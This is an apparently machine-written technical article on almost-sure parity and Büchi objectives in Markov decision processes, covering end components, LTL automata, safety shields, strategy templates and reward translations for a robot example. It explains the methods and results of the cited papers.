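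The MEC of the Dock, Corridor and Ramp now has an odd largest priority. Yet the robot can win inside it by always driving slowly, because a smaller end component, the Dock and the Corridor with "go" and "slow", has largest priority 2. So the algorithm has to look inside MECs as well:

1. For each even priority $k$, delete all states with a priority above $k$ and clean up as before.
2. Compute the MECs of what remains, and keep those that contain a state with priority $k$.
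3. Go back to the full model and find the states that can almost surely reach any component kept for any $k$.

*Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) describes this procedure for the convention in which the smallest priority determines the outcome, and the steps above translate it to the convention used here. The procedure requires one MEC decomposition per even priority and a single reachability computation. *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* (2011) uses the same rounds for a harder objective that combines parity with a condition on the long-run average reward.

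In the example, only $k=2$ matters. The algorithm deletes the Ramp and "fast", and keeps the Dock and the Corridor with "go", "slow" and "wait". In the full model, the robot can reach this component almost surely from both the Lobby and the Ramp, so the Ramp is a winning state even though it lies outside every good end component. The robot can drive fast a hundred times and still win, as long as it eventually stops driving fast.

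The earlier proof needs only a small change. In a component kept for $k$, no priority exceeds $k$, so an agent that visits all of the component's states infinitely often wins. Conversely, a winning run almost surely settles in an end component whose largest priority is some even $k$. The deletions for this $k$ leave that end component intact, and it lies inside a kept MEC.

Kept components for different $k$ may overlap. In a state that belongs to several, a memoryless agent can follow the component with the smallest $k$ and head for the nearest state of priority $k$ in it. The agent then switches only to smaller $k$, so it switches finitely often and wins in the component where it ends up.

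For some other objectives, only the test for a good component changes. If the robot has to keep visiting several places, the algorithm keeps the MECs that contain all of them. A pure memoryless policy may not be enough in this case, because reaching two of the places may require different actions from the same corridor.

It is much harder to decide whether an agent can almost surely visit each of several places at least once. Chatterjee and colleagues list that problem as PSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The agent has to remember which places it has already visited, and there are exponentially many combinations. An agent that keeps visiting every state of a MEC forever doesn't have to remember this.

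The algorithm can also handle a Streett objective, which consists of conditional rules of the form "if the run visits $L$ infinitely often, it must also visit $U$ infinitely often". When a candidate component contains states of $L$ but none of $U$, the algorithm deletes those states of $L$. It then repeatedly removes actions that could leave the remaining set and states that have no actions left, and decomposes the rest into new candidate components.

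### Rules about the order of events

Priorities on the robot's own states can't express a rule such as "after coming off the Ramp, visit the Dock before going onto the Ramp again", because whether the robot may enter the Ramp now depends on what it did earlier.

Designers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for properties of infinite runs. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) defines LTL formulas as combinations of basic statements, such as "the robot is at the Dock", using "not", "and", "next" and "until". "Eventually" ($\mathbf{F}$) and "always" ($\mathbf{G}$) are shorthand for combinations of these. The robot's original objective is $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{unsafe} \wedge \mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,\text{dock}$, which means that it is never in an unsafe state and that at every moment a visit to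 the Dock still lies ahead.

The standard method translates the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the run state by state and records what matters for the rule. For the Ramp rule, four automaton states are enough: "clear", "on the Ramp", "Dock due" and "broken". The method then builds the product MDP, in which each state pairs a robot state with an automaton state. The robot's actions change the robot state with the usual probabilities, and the automaton state updates accordingly.

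The product is also a finite MDP, so the algorithm applies to it. The unsafe pairs are those with the Pit or with "broken", and the goal pairs are those with the Dock. The Corridor now appears in several pairs, so step 1 can delete "fast" where a visit to the Dock is due, because the action may lead to the Ramp and break the rule, and keep it where the automaton is in "clear". A memoryless policy on the product therefore gives the robot a finite-memory policy that remembers only the current state of the automaton.

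The product gives the right answer only if the automaton is deterministic enough. A deterministic automaton has one next state for each input. A nondeterministic one may have several, and it accepts a run if at least one series of choices leads to acceptance. In the product, the agent has to make these choices without knowing how the run will continue.

For example, suppose a lift takes a robot to the east or west wing of a building, with probability one half each, and the robot can never leave that wing. The rule requires the robot to end up in one of the two wings for good, so every run satisfies it. A nondeterministic automaton for this rule might have to guess "east" or "west" before the lift moves. It accepts exactly the right runs, since one of the two guesses is always correct. But an agent in the product has to choose a guess before it knows where the lift will go, and is right only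 half the time, so the algorithm would wrongly conclude that the robot can't satisfy the rule almost surely.

This kind of error is at least cautious. An unsuitable automaton can hide a winning policy, but it can't make a losing one look winning, because every run that the product accepts satisfies the rule.

Deterministic automata avoid the problem, but deterministic Büchi automata can't express every LTL formula. Deterministic Rabin automata can, but they may be doubly exponentially large. Their size is one reason why *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata instead. These have an initial part and an accepting part. The automaton can jump from the initial part to the accepting part without reading input, and it can never go back. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*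 (2026) explains that the product can treat the remaining choices as extra actions of the agent.

In the robot example, such an extra action can be a commitment. The requirement is again that trips over the Ramp eventually stop. In the initial part of the automaton, the robot may use the Ramp freely. At any time it can take the action "commit", which moves the automaton to the accepting part, where one more visit to the Ramp means failure. After committing, the robot has to avoid "fast". This gives the same winning behaviour as priority 3 on the Ramp.

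Every LTL formula has a limit-deterministic automaton, but not every limit-deterministic automaton is suitable. The one for the lift, for example, would fail in the way described if its only jumps were at the very start. In *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019) call the suitable automata good-for-MDPs. An automaton qualifies if, for every finite MDP, the best probability of acceptance in the product equals the best probability of satisfying the rule. Some automata that are not limit-deterministic also qualify, and Hahn and colleagues report that using them can help reinforcement learning considerably.

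### Waiting forever

An agent that stays in the winning region does not necessarily win. In the Corridor, a robot that always waits never reaches the Dock, even though "wait" is safe and belongs to the good MEC. After any finite number of waits, the robot can still win with probability one.

Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), in *Games on Graphs*, describe the same trap in a small game. Every position has the best possible value, and the player always moves to one with that value but never reaches the target. They explain that "some notion of progress is missing".

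Checking actions one at a time cannot reveal the fault, because no single wait is a mistake and the robot fails only if it never stops waiting. The memoryless policy described earlier avoids this by choosing actions that may shorten the path to the Dock, which "wait" never does. Choosing actions at random also works if "slow" or "fast" keeps a fixed positive probability, as does limiting the number of waits in a row.

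### No deadline

Even a winning policy can be extremely slow. Suppose the robot chooses uniformly among "slow", "fast" and "wait" in the Corridor, and always backs off the Ramp. Let $c$ and $r$ be the mean numbers of steps to the Dock from the Corridor and from the Ramp. They satisfy

$$c = 1 + \tfrac13(0.5\,c) + \tfrac13(0.1\,r) + \tfrac13 c, \qquad r = 1 + 0.8\,c + 0.2\,r.$$

The second equation gives $r = c + 1.25$, and substituting this into the first gives $c \approx 2.23$. One more step takes the robot from the Dock to the Corridor, so the mean return time is about 3.23 steps.

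If the robot waits with probability $w$ and otherwise chooses "slow" or "fast" with equal probability, its mean return time is approximately $1.09 + 1.43/(1-w)$.

| Probability of waiting | Mean return time in steps | Dock visited infinitely often, almost surely? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.2 | yes |
| 0.99 | 144 | yes |
| 0.999999 | 1.4 million | yes |
| 1 | never returns | no |

The guarantee holds for every $w$ below one, so it puts no upper limit on the mean return time. A robot with memory can do even worse by doubling its waiting time after each visit. If the waiting time starts at one step, the robot waits more than a million steps after the twentieth visit. The share of time it spends at the Dock goes to zero, but it still almost surely visits the Dock infinitely often.

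The owner might therefore demand a return within ten steps, every time. A deadline is a safety condition, and an automaton can check it by counting steps. But the algorithm deletes every state in the product, so the winning region is empty. No action in the Corridor is certain to reach the Dock in one step, so step 1 of the algorithm deletes the Corridor with one step left. It then deletes the Corridor with two steps left for the same reason, and so on back to the Dock and the Lobby. A robot that always drives slowly misses the deadline on any given return with probability 1/512, so over infinitely many returns it almost surely misses at least once.

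*Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (Berthon, Katoen and Winkler, 2024) gives an example of a task that ends. A game-show contestant rolls a die on which three faces mean "roll again" and the other three win a bike. A contestant who can keep rolling without limit wins the bike almost surely. But the show is on live television, so the number of rolls must have a limit fixed in advance. With a limit of ten, the probability of not winning the bike with this die is 1/1024. A higher limit lowers that probability, but never to zero.

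A more realistic requirement would bound the mean return time or the share of returns that are late. To check such a bound, the designer needs the numerical probabilities as well as the support.

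## Can an action filter or a reward make a learning agent keep the guarantee?

A designer who knows the winning region could give the robot one winning policy. But the robot usually still has something to learn, such as which routes wear out its wheels, so the designer would like to leave it as many choices as possible. One way is to add a filter that blocks some of the robot's actions before they take effect. Another is to reward the robot for reaching the goal and rely on learning for the rest.

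### A filter for safety alone

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute such a filter, or shield, from a temporal logic specification. The shield can be placed before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions for every decision, or after the learner, where it replaces the chosen action only if that action would violate the specification. Control engineers already wanted controllers that forbid as little as possible, an idea that Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo (2024), in *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control*, trace to work by Ramadge and Wonham in 1987.

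For safety alone, the first step of the winning-region algorithm gives the right filter, which allows exactly the actions that survive the deletions. An agent that obeys this filter can never reach an unsafe state, whichever allowed actions it chooses. The filter never blocks an agent that would be safe without it, because every blocked action may lead to a state from which no policy can rule out an accident. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, in *Permissive strategies*, prove that two-player safety games likewise always have a most permissive winning strategy, which needs no memory and allows everything that any winning strategy allows. Heck and colleagues state the same result for shields in MDPs when the permitted probability of an accident is zero.

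The filter separates safety from learning. The designer computes it once from the support, and the learner can then use any algorithm and any reward without changing the filter. The filter has to stay in place after training, because an agent that trained behind it has never jumped and so has learned nothing about jumping.

On the robot, this filter blocks only "jump", so the robot can still take the shortcut and end up in the Storeroom.

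### Keeping the goal within reach

The obvious improvement is to allow only actions that keep the robot in the winning region, which also blocks "shortcut". The robot can then still win with probability one from every state it reaches.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, build shields of this kind. They write specifications in GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic in which the designer lists assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must meet if those assumptions hold. Both lists can include conditions that must hold again and again. Solving a GR(1) specification takes polynomial time, whereas full LTL takes doubly exponential time. The shield allows every action that keeps the system in the winning region. According to their proposition, the goals then remain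 achievable from every state the system visits, but the shield does not enforce them.

They mainly study what happens when an assumption turns out to be false. In their first test, a controller must run a pump when the water in a mine is high and switch it off when there is methane. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. In deployment they do, and the two guarantees then contradict each other. The adaptive shield detects the violation, uses a logic-based learning program to weaken the specification as little as possible, and computes a new shield from the weakened specification.

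| Controller in the mine | Mean reward in deployment | Share of runs that met the repaired guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Learner without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learner with a fixed shield for both guarantees | −747 | 0% |
| Learner with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller for the repaired specification | −1018 | 100% |

The learner with the fixed shield had met the guarantees in all its training runs, so training did not reveal the problem. The adaptive shield kept most of the reward that the fixed controller gave up, and it overrode the learner in 19% of steps, compared with 40% for the fixed shield.

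The second test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen and should reach divers at various depths. In deployment, the oxygen ran out twice as fast below a certain level. Fixed shields built for the old oxygen model succeeded in at most 1% of runs. The adaptive shield succeeded in all of them, partly because it stopped requiring the submarine to reach depths it could no longer reach safely, so its perfect score is for a weaker specification. Two standard methods that learn under a constraint on expected cost were just as safe but earned less than half the reward.

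The mine also shows that a goal can depend on assumptions about the environment. The team wanted high water to be cleared again and again, but the solver found that no controller could guarantee this, since methane might stay forever and keep the pump off. They had to add the assumption that two methane-free steps in a row keep occurring. GR(1) treats the environment as an opponent, so a designer has to write such assumptions down. In an MDP, they follow from the model if the probability of the assumed event never falls below some fixed positive number.

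None of this makes an agent pursue its goal. The filter for the winning region always allows "wait" in the Corridor, so a robot that waits there forever obeys the filter.

### Why no filter for the goal is the best one

For a Büchi objective, no filter can block only the waits that do harm. The robot example proves this.

In this example, no filter can be both sound and fully permissive, as a good filter would be. A filter is sound if every policy that obeys it visits the Dock infinitely often almost surely, and fully permissive if it never blocks an action of a winning policy. For any number $n$, the policy that waits $n$ times in the Corridor and drives slowly from then on wins with probability one, so a fully permissive filter has to allow the $n$-th wait. It therefore allows the policy that always waits, which never reaches the Dock, so it isn't sound.

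Every sound filter can also be made more permissive and stay sound, so none is the best. A sound filter must block "wait" at some point, say after $k$ waits in a row. If we change it to allow one more wait there, and only slow driving after that wait, the new filter is still sound and allows something that the old one didn't.

Bernet and colleagues show that this is normal for two-player games. Suppose some infinite path stays in the winning region but loses. The player can follow any finite prefix of that path and then switch to a winning strategy, so a most permissive strategy has to allow every finite prefix, and therefore the whole losing path. A most permissive winning strategy can therefore exist only if every path that stays in the winning region wins, which makes the game equivalent to a safety game.

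Their smallest example has two vertices and one player, who can stay at the first vertex for as long as desired or step to the second and come back. In the convention used here, the player may visit the second vertex only finitely often. Any finite limit on those visits meets this condition, so whatever limit one chooses, a higher one would also have worked.

### Counting waits and forcing chance

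The practical repairs all give up some winning policies. In the simplest, Bernet and colleagues construct a strategy that allows every play that any memoryless winning strategy allows. For a Büchi objective, they count visits to non-goal states since the last goal visit and block moves that would push the count above the number of non-goal states. A memoryless winning strategy never exceeds this limit, because it would have to repeat a state without visiting the goal in between, and the play could then repeat that loop forever. The limit turns the game into a safety game, which has a most permissive filter.

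When outcomes are random, the counter should limit the robot's waits between visits to the Dock rather than all its steps. Slow driving can fail any number of times in a row, so a limit on all steps is the same as the deadline from the previous section and leaves no winning state. With a limit of ten waits, the robot eventually has to drive, and driving gets it to the Dock almost surely.

Another repair is to force some randomness. The filter restricts the robot to the winning region and gives each remaining action at least some fixed positive probability whenever it is available. The robot then almost surely keeps returning to the goal, as it does under the random policy inside an end component. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) remark in *Follow the STARs* that any policy with positive probability on every action wins inside a suitable component, even without a shield. If the policy depends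 on the history, this claim needs the fixed lower bound, because a robot whose probability of driving halves at every step may wait forever.

Forced randomness does not steer the robot toward its goal. Suppose the robot would rather wait, and the filter makes it choose uniformly at random in 1% of its decisions. It then waits about 99.3% of the time and returns to the Dock once every 215 steps on average. Forced randomness can also violate a parity objective. If trips over the Ramp have to stop eventually, a robot that is forced to choose "fast" now and then will never stop making them.

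### Strategy templates

A more flexible repair separates the description of the winning policies from their enforcement. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, describe a large set of winning strategies with three kinds of local condition, which together they call a strategy template:

- An unsafe action must never occur.
- A co-live action may occur only finitely often.
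- For a live group of actions, if the run visits the states where these actions are available infinitely often, it must also use some action of the group infinitely often.

For the robot, "jump" and "shortcut" are unsafe, and "slow" and "fast" form a live group in the Corridor. If trips over the Ramp must eventually stop, "fast" also becomes co-live, so only "slow" can satisfy the live group.

Computing a template takes no longer in the worst case than computing a single winning strategy. The template also makes changes easier. If the slow gear breaks, the robot can satisfy the live group with "fast" without anyone solving the model again. A conflict arises only if "fast" is also co-live, and then the designer has to recompute. To add a new objective, the designer computes its template, joins it to the old one and checks for the same kind of conflict. This method can miss part of the winning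 region, but it found all of it in each of the 1400 benchmark games in the 2023 paper.

In general, a template still leaves out some winning strategies. In one of the paper's examples, a player can go straight to the goal or take a detour, where an opponent sends the player either on to the goal or back. The computed template requires the player to make the direct move infinitely often. A player who always tries the detour first, and goes directly only after being sent back, also wins. But if the opponent always sends the player on to the goal, the player never makes the direct move, so the strategy violates the template.

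In the robot example, a policy wins almost surely exactly when it almost surely satisfies the template, because "slow" and "fast" are the only ways into the Dock within the winning region. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because a template is a condition on whole infinite runs, and no finite stretch of waiting breaks a live group. A filter, however, has to cut off the waiting at some particular moment.

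The 2023 algorithm is for games without chance, where an opponent could make every slow drive fail. Phalakarn and colleagues extended templates to stochastic games, which include MDPs. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) covers games in which both players move at once.

### From template to filter

The shields in *Follow the STARs* turn a template into a filter by adjusting the agent's action probabilities. Each shield sets the probability of an unsafe action to zero. It lowers the probability of a co-live action by $\gamma$ for each time the agent has used it, and raises the probabilities of the actions in a live group by $\gamma$ for each visit since the agent last used the group. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one, removes actions whose probability is at or below a threshold $\theta$, and rescales again.

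Suppose the robot wants to wait with probability 0.98 and to choose "slow" and "fast" with probability 0.01 each. Let $\gamma$ be 0.1 and $\theta$ be 0.05. After $k$ waits in a row, the probability of another wait before the threshold applies is

$$\frac{0.98}{1+0.2k}.$$

This is about 0.33 after ten waits. After 93 waits it falls to 0.05, so the shield removes "wait" and the robot has to drive. The shield therefore acts as a gradual limit on waiting, and $\gamma$ and $\theta$ determine where that limit lies.

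Anand and colleagues prove that for any $\gamma$ above zero, the shielded agent meets the objective almost surely from every winning state. Their proof needs the support of the MDP but not its probabilities. It also assumes that the agent gives every action a positive probability before shielding. If the agent jumps with probability one, the shield has no other action's probability to rescale. Giving every other action a small probability first fixes this.

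They also prove that the shield can interfere as little as the designer likes over any fixed number of steps, if $\gamma$ and $\theta$ are small enough. For a Büchi objective in which the whole model is winning and strongly connected, the agent's long-run average reward can stay within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of its value without the shield, but the agent then visits the goal rarely. Raising $\gamma$ makes visits more frequent. When outcomes are random, though, choosing $\gamma$ cannot guarantee every desired frequency, because the frequency also depends on the transition probabilities.

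In experiments on 383 random grids, a simulated robot followed a policy trained to collect rewards, while the template-based shield made it keep visiting another region. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited that region much more often than a robot that only added random moves to the policy. Visits by the robot with random moves always remained very infrequent, as expected, because random moves reach the region only by chance.

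### A filter for a small risk

A shield that guarantees safety with probability one can block most of an agent's choices. Heck and colleagues tested shields on a slippery corridor of 15 states with a pit. The classical safety shield allowed only 2% of the choices of an agent trained for reward alone, although without a shield that agent fell with probability 0.125. An owner who can accept a 10% risk might want a filter that blocks less.

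A simple filter judges each action separately and allows it if it raises the smallest achievable risk by at most a fixed amount. In the robot example, a filter with a limit of 5% per action allows every jump, because each one adds only 1%. It therefore allows endless jumping, which almost surely ends in the Pit.

So the filter has to take the history into account, and even then it can't be ideal. Heck and colleagues prove that for every bound strictly between zero and one, there is a small MDP in which no shield both keeps the risk within the bound and allows every policy that already meets it. In the example for a bound of one half, a fair coin sends the agent to the left or right room, and each room has a harmless action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room, whichever it is, dies with probability exactly one half. That is within the bound, so the shield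 must not interfere. The shield therefore has to allow the fatal action in both rooms, and an agent that takes it in both dies for certain.

The difficulty is that the bound applies to all possible runs together, while the shield has information about only one. Whether the fatal action is acceptable in the left room depends on what the agent would have done in the right room.

Heck and colleagues study two opposite assumptions about the runs that did not happen. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have been as careful as possible in those runs. It never blocks a policy that meets the bound, but its safety guarantee is weak. The shield adds up the extra risk of each choice so far, weighted by the probability of the history that led to it. For a robot that starts in the Corridor, always drives fast and always jumps, the first jump counts for at most $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$.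 Later jumps count for much less because they lie at the end of less likely histories. The total never reaches 0.0012, so a shield with a bound of 5% never intervenes, and the robot falls almost surely.

The pessimistic shield assumes the worst case for the other runs. This keeps the risk within the bound but blocks far too much. On the robot, it normally blocks every jump, just like the classical shield. However, if the robot risks the Storeroom and completes 59 successful shortcuts in a row, the shield then permits any action, including a jump. The probability of getting that far is below 5%, so even a certain fall afterwards would respect the bound.

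Between these extremes are what the paper calls saturated shields. A saturated shield respects the bound but would break it if it allowed any additional policy. At least one always exists, whereas a sound filter for the Dock can always be relaxed a little further. Most models have many saturated shields, which allow different policies. In the coin example, one permits the fatal action on the left and another permits it on the right.

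Heck and colleagues work toward such shields by starting from the classical shield and adding recorded choices one at a time. They keep each addition only if the worst policy that the shield allows still meets the bound. One version does this while the agent is running. It blocks a new choice at first and may allow it from the next episode on. Changing the shield in the middle of an episode can break the bound.

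The experiments compared the shields on four models, with three agents and three bounds. In the slippery corridor with a bound of 10%, the shield built from recorded choices allowed 20% of the reward-driven agent's choices instead of 2%, and the agent's risk was 10%. In a power-management model, a reward-driven agent had a 47.9% probability of reaching a bad state. The filter that checked each action separately changed nothing, even with a bound of 1%. With a bound of 5%, the constructed shield reduced the risk to 5% and allowed 85% of the choices, while the classical shield allowed 77%. In most cases, 40,000 recorded steps were enough to get close to the best result.

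These shields need the numerical probabilities, whereas the classical shield needs only their support, and they provide no guarantee about the goal. They also limit the total risk over an endless run, so a 5% bound allows the robot only five jumps in its lifetime.

### Paying for visits to the goal

A filter needs a model, but many learning algorithms have none and learn from rewards alone. Much research therefore tries to translate the objective into a reward. The usual method runs an automaton for the objective alongside the environment and rewards the agent whenever the automaton accepts. Hahn and colleagues (2019) and Hasanbeig and colleagues developed versions for good-for-MDPs and limit-deterministic automata. For the robot, the simplest such reward is 1 for every arrival at the Dock.

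Most algorithms discount future rewards, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts only $\lambda^t$ times as much, for some discount factor $\lambda$ below one. This keeps the total finite, but it also makes haste worth some danger. Let $D$ be the value of arriving at the Dock, including the reward for that arrival. A robot on the Ramp that jumps gets there in one step with probability 0.99, so the jump is worth $0.99\lambda D$. If it always drives fast and always backs off, let $c$ and $r$ be the values of the Corridor and the Ramp. They satisfy

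$$c = \lambda(0.9\,D + 0.1\,r), \qquad r = \lambda(0.8\,c + 0.2\,r).$$

| Discount factor | Value of a jump | Value of backing off | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.980 $D$ | 0.975 $D$ | jump |
| 0.995 | 0.985 $D$ | 0.988 $D$ | back off |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that learns perfectly will jump every time it lands on the Ramp, so it ends up in the Pit almost surely. More training wouldn't help, because jumping is already optimal for the robot's reward.

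The two choices are equally good at a critical discount factor of about 0.9933. If a jump failed once in a thousand attempts, the critical value would be about 0.9993, and at one in a million it would be about 0.9999993. For small probabilities, the gap between the critical value and one is roughly two thirds of the probability of a fall. So whatever discount factor the designer picks, the robot will accept the risk of a fall if its probability is small enough, and if it keeps taking that risk forever, it will eventually fall. To choose the factor correctly, the designer would have to know how small the probability of a fall can be.

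This is why such translations are guaranteed to give the right policy only if the discount factor is close enough to one. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, point out that this threshold is hard to estimate because it depends on the unknown dynamics, and that most algorithms for discounted values become less stable as the factor approaches one.

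Another approach drops discounting. In the construction by Hahn and colleagues, each acceptance ends the run successfully with a small probability, and the agent maximizes the probability of such an ending. A policy that almost surely visits the Dock infinitely often has value 1, and any policy that might stop visiting it has a lower value. In the robot example, this ranks the policies correctly, however small the probability of a fall. But waiting once and then driving also has value 1, so "wait" and "slow" have the same value in the Corridor, and an agent that picks any action of the highest value may wait forever. Discounting every step would break the tie in favour of driving, but it would also bring back the critical value.

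### Average reward

For a task that never ends, the long-run average reward per step is a more natural measure. A robot that drives fast and backs off reaches the Dock once every 2.25 steps, so its average is 0.44. One that always drives slowly averages 0.33. One that waits forever averages 0, as does one that keeps jumping, because it almost surely ends in the Pit. This measure has no discount factor, so the ranking is correct for every positive probability of a fall.

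Maximizing the average reward can still break the guarantee, because the average depends on how often the robot visits a dock, and the guarantee requires only that it never stop returning to one. Suppose a successful jump took the robot to another building, where it could visit a dock at every step. A single jump would then give an expected average of 0.99, compared with 0.44 without risk. A robot that maximizes its average would jump and lose with probability 0.01, although it could have won with probability one.

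Kazemi and colleagues rule out this case by assumption. They consider communicating MDPs, in which every state is reachable from every other under some policy, so nothing the agent does is irreversible. They also restrict the objective to absolute liveness, which means that a satisfying run still satisfies the objective after any finite prefix is added to it. "Visit the Dock infinitely often" qualifies, but "never enter the Pit" doesn't. In a communicating MDP, the maximum probability of satisfying an absolute liveness objective is either zero or one.

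The product of an MDP with an automaton may not be communicating even if the MDP is. For example, a robot that takes the "commit" action from the previous section too early and then visits the Ramp gets stuck in failure. Kazemi and colleagues therefore construct a reward machine, an automaton that gives rewards, so that the product stays communicating. A policy with the best average reward in this product gives a finite-memory policy with the best probability of meeting the objective. They prove that their algorithm converges without knowing the transitions or resetting the environment. Another version maximizes a second reward among the policies that are best for the objective. They also extend the results to weakly communicating MDPs, which may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy.

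A 2024 paper by Le, Wagner and colleagues removes the restriction on the MDP. It uses a finite-memory reward machine to translate every omega-regular objective, a class that includes all LTL formulas, into an average reward while preserving the optimal policies. It then shows that an agent can learn these policies by solving a sequence of discounted problems whose discount factors approach one. This guarantee again holds only in the limit, and the agent cannot tell at any finite time that it has reached an optimal policy.

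The robot's model doesn't satisfy the assumptions of Kazemi and colleagues, because the robot cannot leave the Pit or the Storeroom. A more basic problem is that the algorithm they use converges only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including jumping.

A filter and a reward can make up for each other's weaknesses. If the designer first blocks "jump" and "shortcut", the Lobby, Dock, Corridor and Ramp form a weakly communicating MDP. The robot can try every remaining action forever without an accident, and the average reward leads it to drive fast and back off. Even while learning, it almost surely keeps returning to the Dock, because it keeps using "slow" and "fast". In larger models the winning region may contain several MECs with no way back between them, and the robot would have to learn inside one of them. The designer also has to know which actions to block,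 and knowing the support of the transition probabilities is enough to determine them.

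## If the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not, what can the agent learn without losing the guarantee?

A map of what can happen is enough for the robot's owner to block "jump" and "shortcut". The robot can then find out by working how often a fast drive fails and what a visit to the Dock is worth. Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018), in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, study agents in this position. Such an agent knows the support of the MDP and a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on all positive transition probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. It sees the reward of a transition, a number between 0 and 1, only when it makes that transition. It has to satisfy a parity objective and, subject to that, earn the highest possible average reward in the long run. It has a single endless run with no resets, so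 the guarantee has to hold while the agent is still learning. (The paper lets the smallest priority decide, and this section translates its results.)

For safety alone, the designer could install the filter and use any learning algorithm. For a parity objective, however, Křetínský and colleagues note that a learner whose filter reduces parity to safety may receive arbitrarily less reward than their policies do.

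Suppose the robot earns 1 for every arrival at the Dock, 0.4 for every wait in the Corridor and nothing otherwise. Driving fast and backing off the Ramp still averages 0.444 per step, and waiting forever now averages 0.4. Driving fast is better and also meets the goal, but the robot doesn't know how often fast drives succeed. If they succeeded less than about 82% of the time, waiting forever would average more. After 20 fast drives, there is a 13% chance that at least four have failed, which would put the estimated success rate at 80% or lower. A robot that trusts this estimate, and has everything else right, then waits in the Corridor forever.

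### Why a wrong estimate need not cost the goal

The agent first computes the winning region from the support, as before, and discards every action that may lead out of it.

The agent must then make sure that nothing it learns stops it from returning to the goal. It does this by exploring again and again, which here means choosing uniformly at random among the remaining actions. Let $n$ be the number of states and $m$ the largest number of actions in any state. In a good end component, $n$ steps of exploration lead to a state with the component's largest priority with probability at least

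$$\mu = \left(\frac{p_{\min}}{m}\right)^{n},$$

wherever the agent starts and whatever it believes. As long as it never stops exploring for good, it therefore wins almost surely, just as it would if it explored all the time.

The estimates affect only what the agent does between exploration phases, when it still uses only actions of the component. A wrong estimate can therefore reduce the reward, but it does not break the guarantee that the agent keeps returning to the goal. The same is true of a wrong value for $p_{\min}$, because the argument holds for whatever the true smallest positive probability is. The guarantee can fail only if the support, the set of possible transitions, is wrong.

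For the robot, $\mu$ is only about 0.00004, while the true probability of reaching the Dock from the Corridor in three steps of exploration is about 0.83.

How much reward the agent can secure depends on the component, on the agent's memory and on whether parity must hold almost surely or on every run. Křetínský and colleagues prove the following for an MDP that consists of one end component. Here $\varepsilon$ is a shortfall in average reward and $\gamma$ is the probability of a larger shortfall. The designer can make both as small as desired, but not zero.

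| End component | Parity holds | Memory | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | almost surely | unlimited | the best, almost surely |
| Good | almost surely | finite | within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\gamma$ |
| Not good, but contains a good one | almost surely | finite | within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\gamma$ |
| Good | on every run | unlimited | the best, with probability at least $1-\gamma$ |
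| Not good, but contains a good one | on every run | unlimited | within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\gamma$ |

In a component that is not good, "the best" means the highest average among policies that satisfy the parity objective in the required sense.

### Mistakes that stop and visits that don't

In a good end component, an agent with unlimited memory can learn to act optimally without losing the guarantee. In each episode $i$, it explores for $L_i$ steps, updates its estimates of the transition probabilities from all its exploration so far, computes the best policy for the estimated model and follows that policy for $O_i$ steps.

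The exploitation phase has to be long enough to outweigh all earlier steps, the time the policy takes to approach its long-run average, and the next exploration phase. To determine how accurate the estimates must be, Křetínský and colleagues use a known robustness result. If two MDPs have the same support and rewards, and their probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon p_{\min}/(24n)$, then a memoryless policy that is best in one is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the other. The agent needs $p_{\min}$ to apply this bound. It can then compute phase lengths for which the running average stays within $2^{-i}$ of the best throughout episode $i$, except with probability at most $2^{-i}$.

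The rest of the proof uses the two Borel–Cantelli lemmas. By the first, if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then almost surely only finitely many of the events happen. The probabilities of a bad episode add up to at most $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots = 1$, so almost surely only finitely many episodes are bad. After the last bad episode, the average approaches the best possible value.

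By the second lemma, if the probabilities of independent events have an infinite sum, then almost surely infinitely many of the events happen. Each exploration phase reaches the largest priority with probability at least $\mu$ whatever happened before, which is sufficient even though episodes are not independent. The parity objective therefore holds almost surely.

The same sums determined the outcome for the jumping robot. A learner has to keep the sum of its mistake probabilities finite while its probabilities of reaching the goal add up to infinity.

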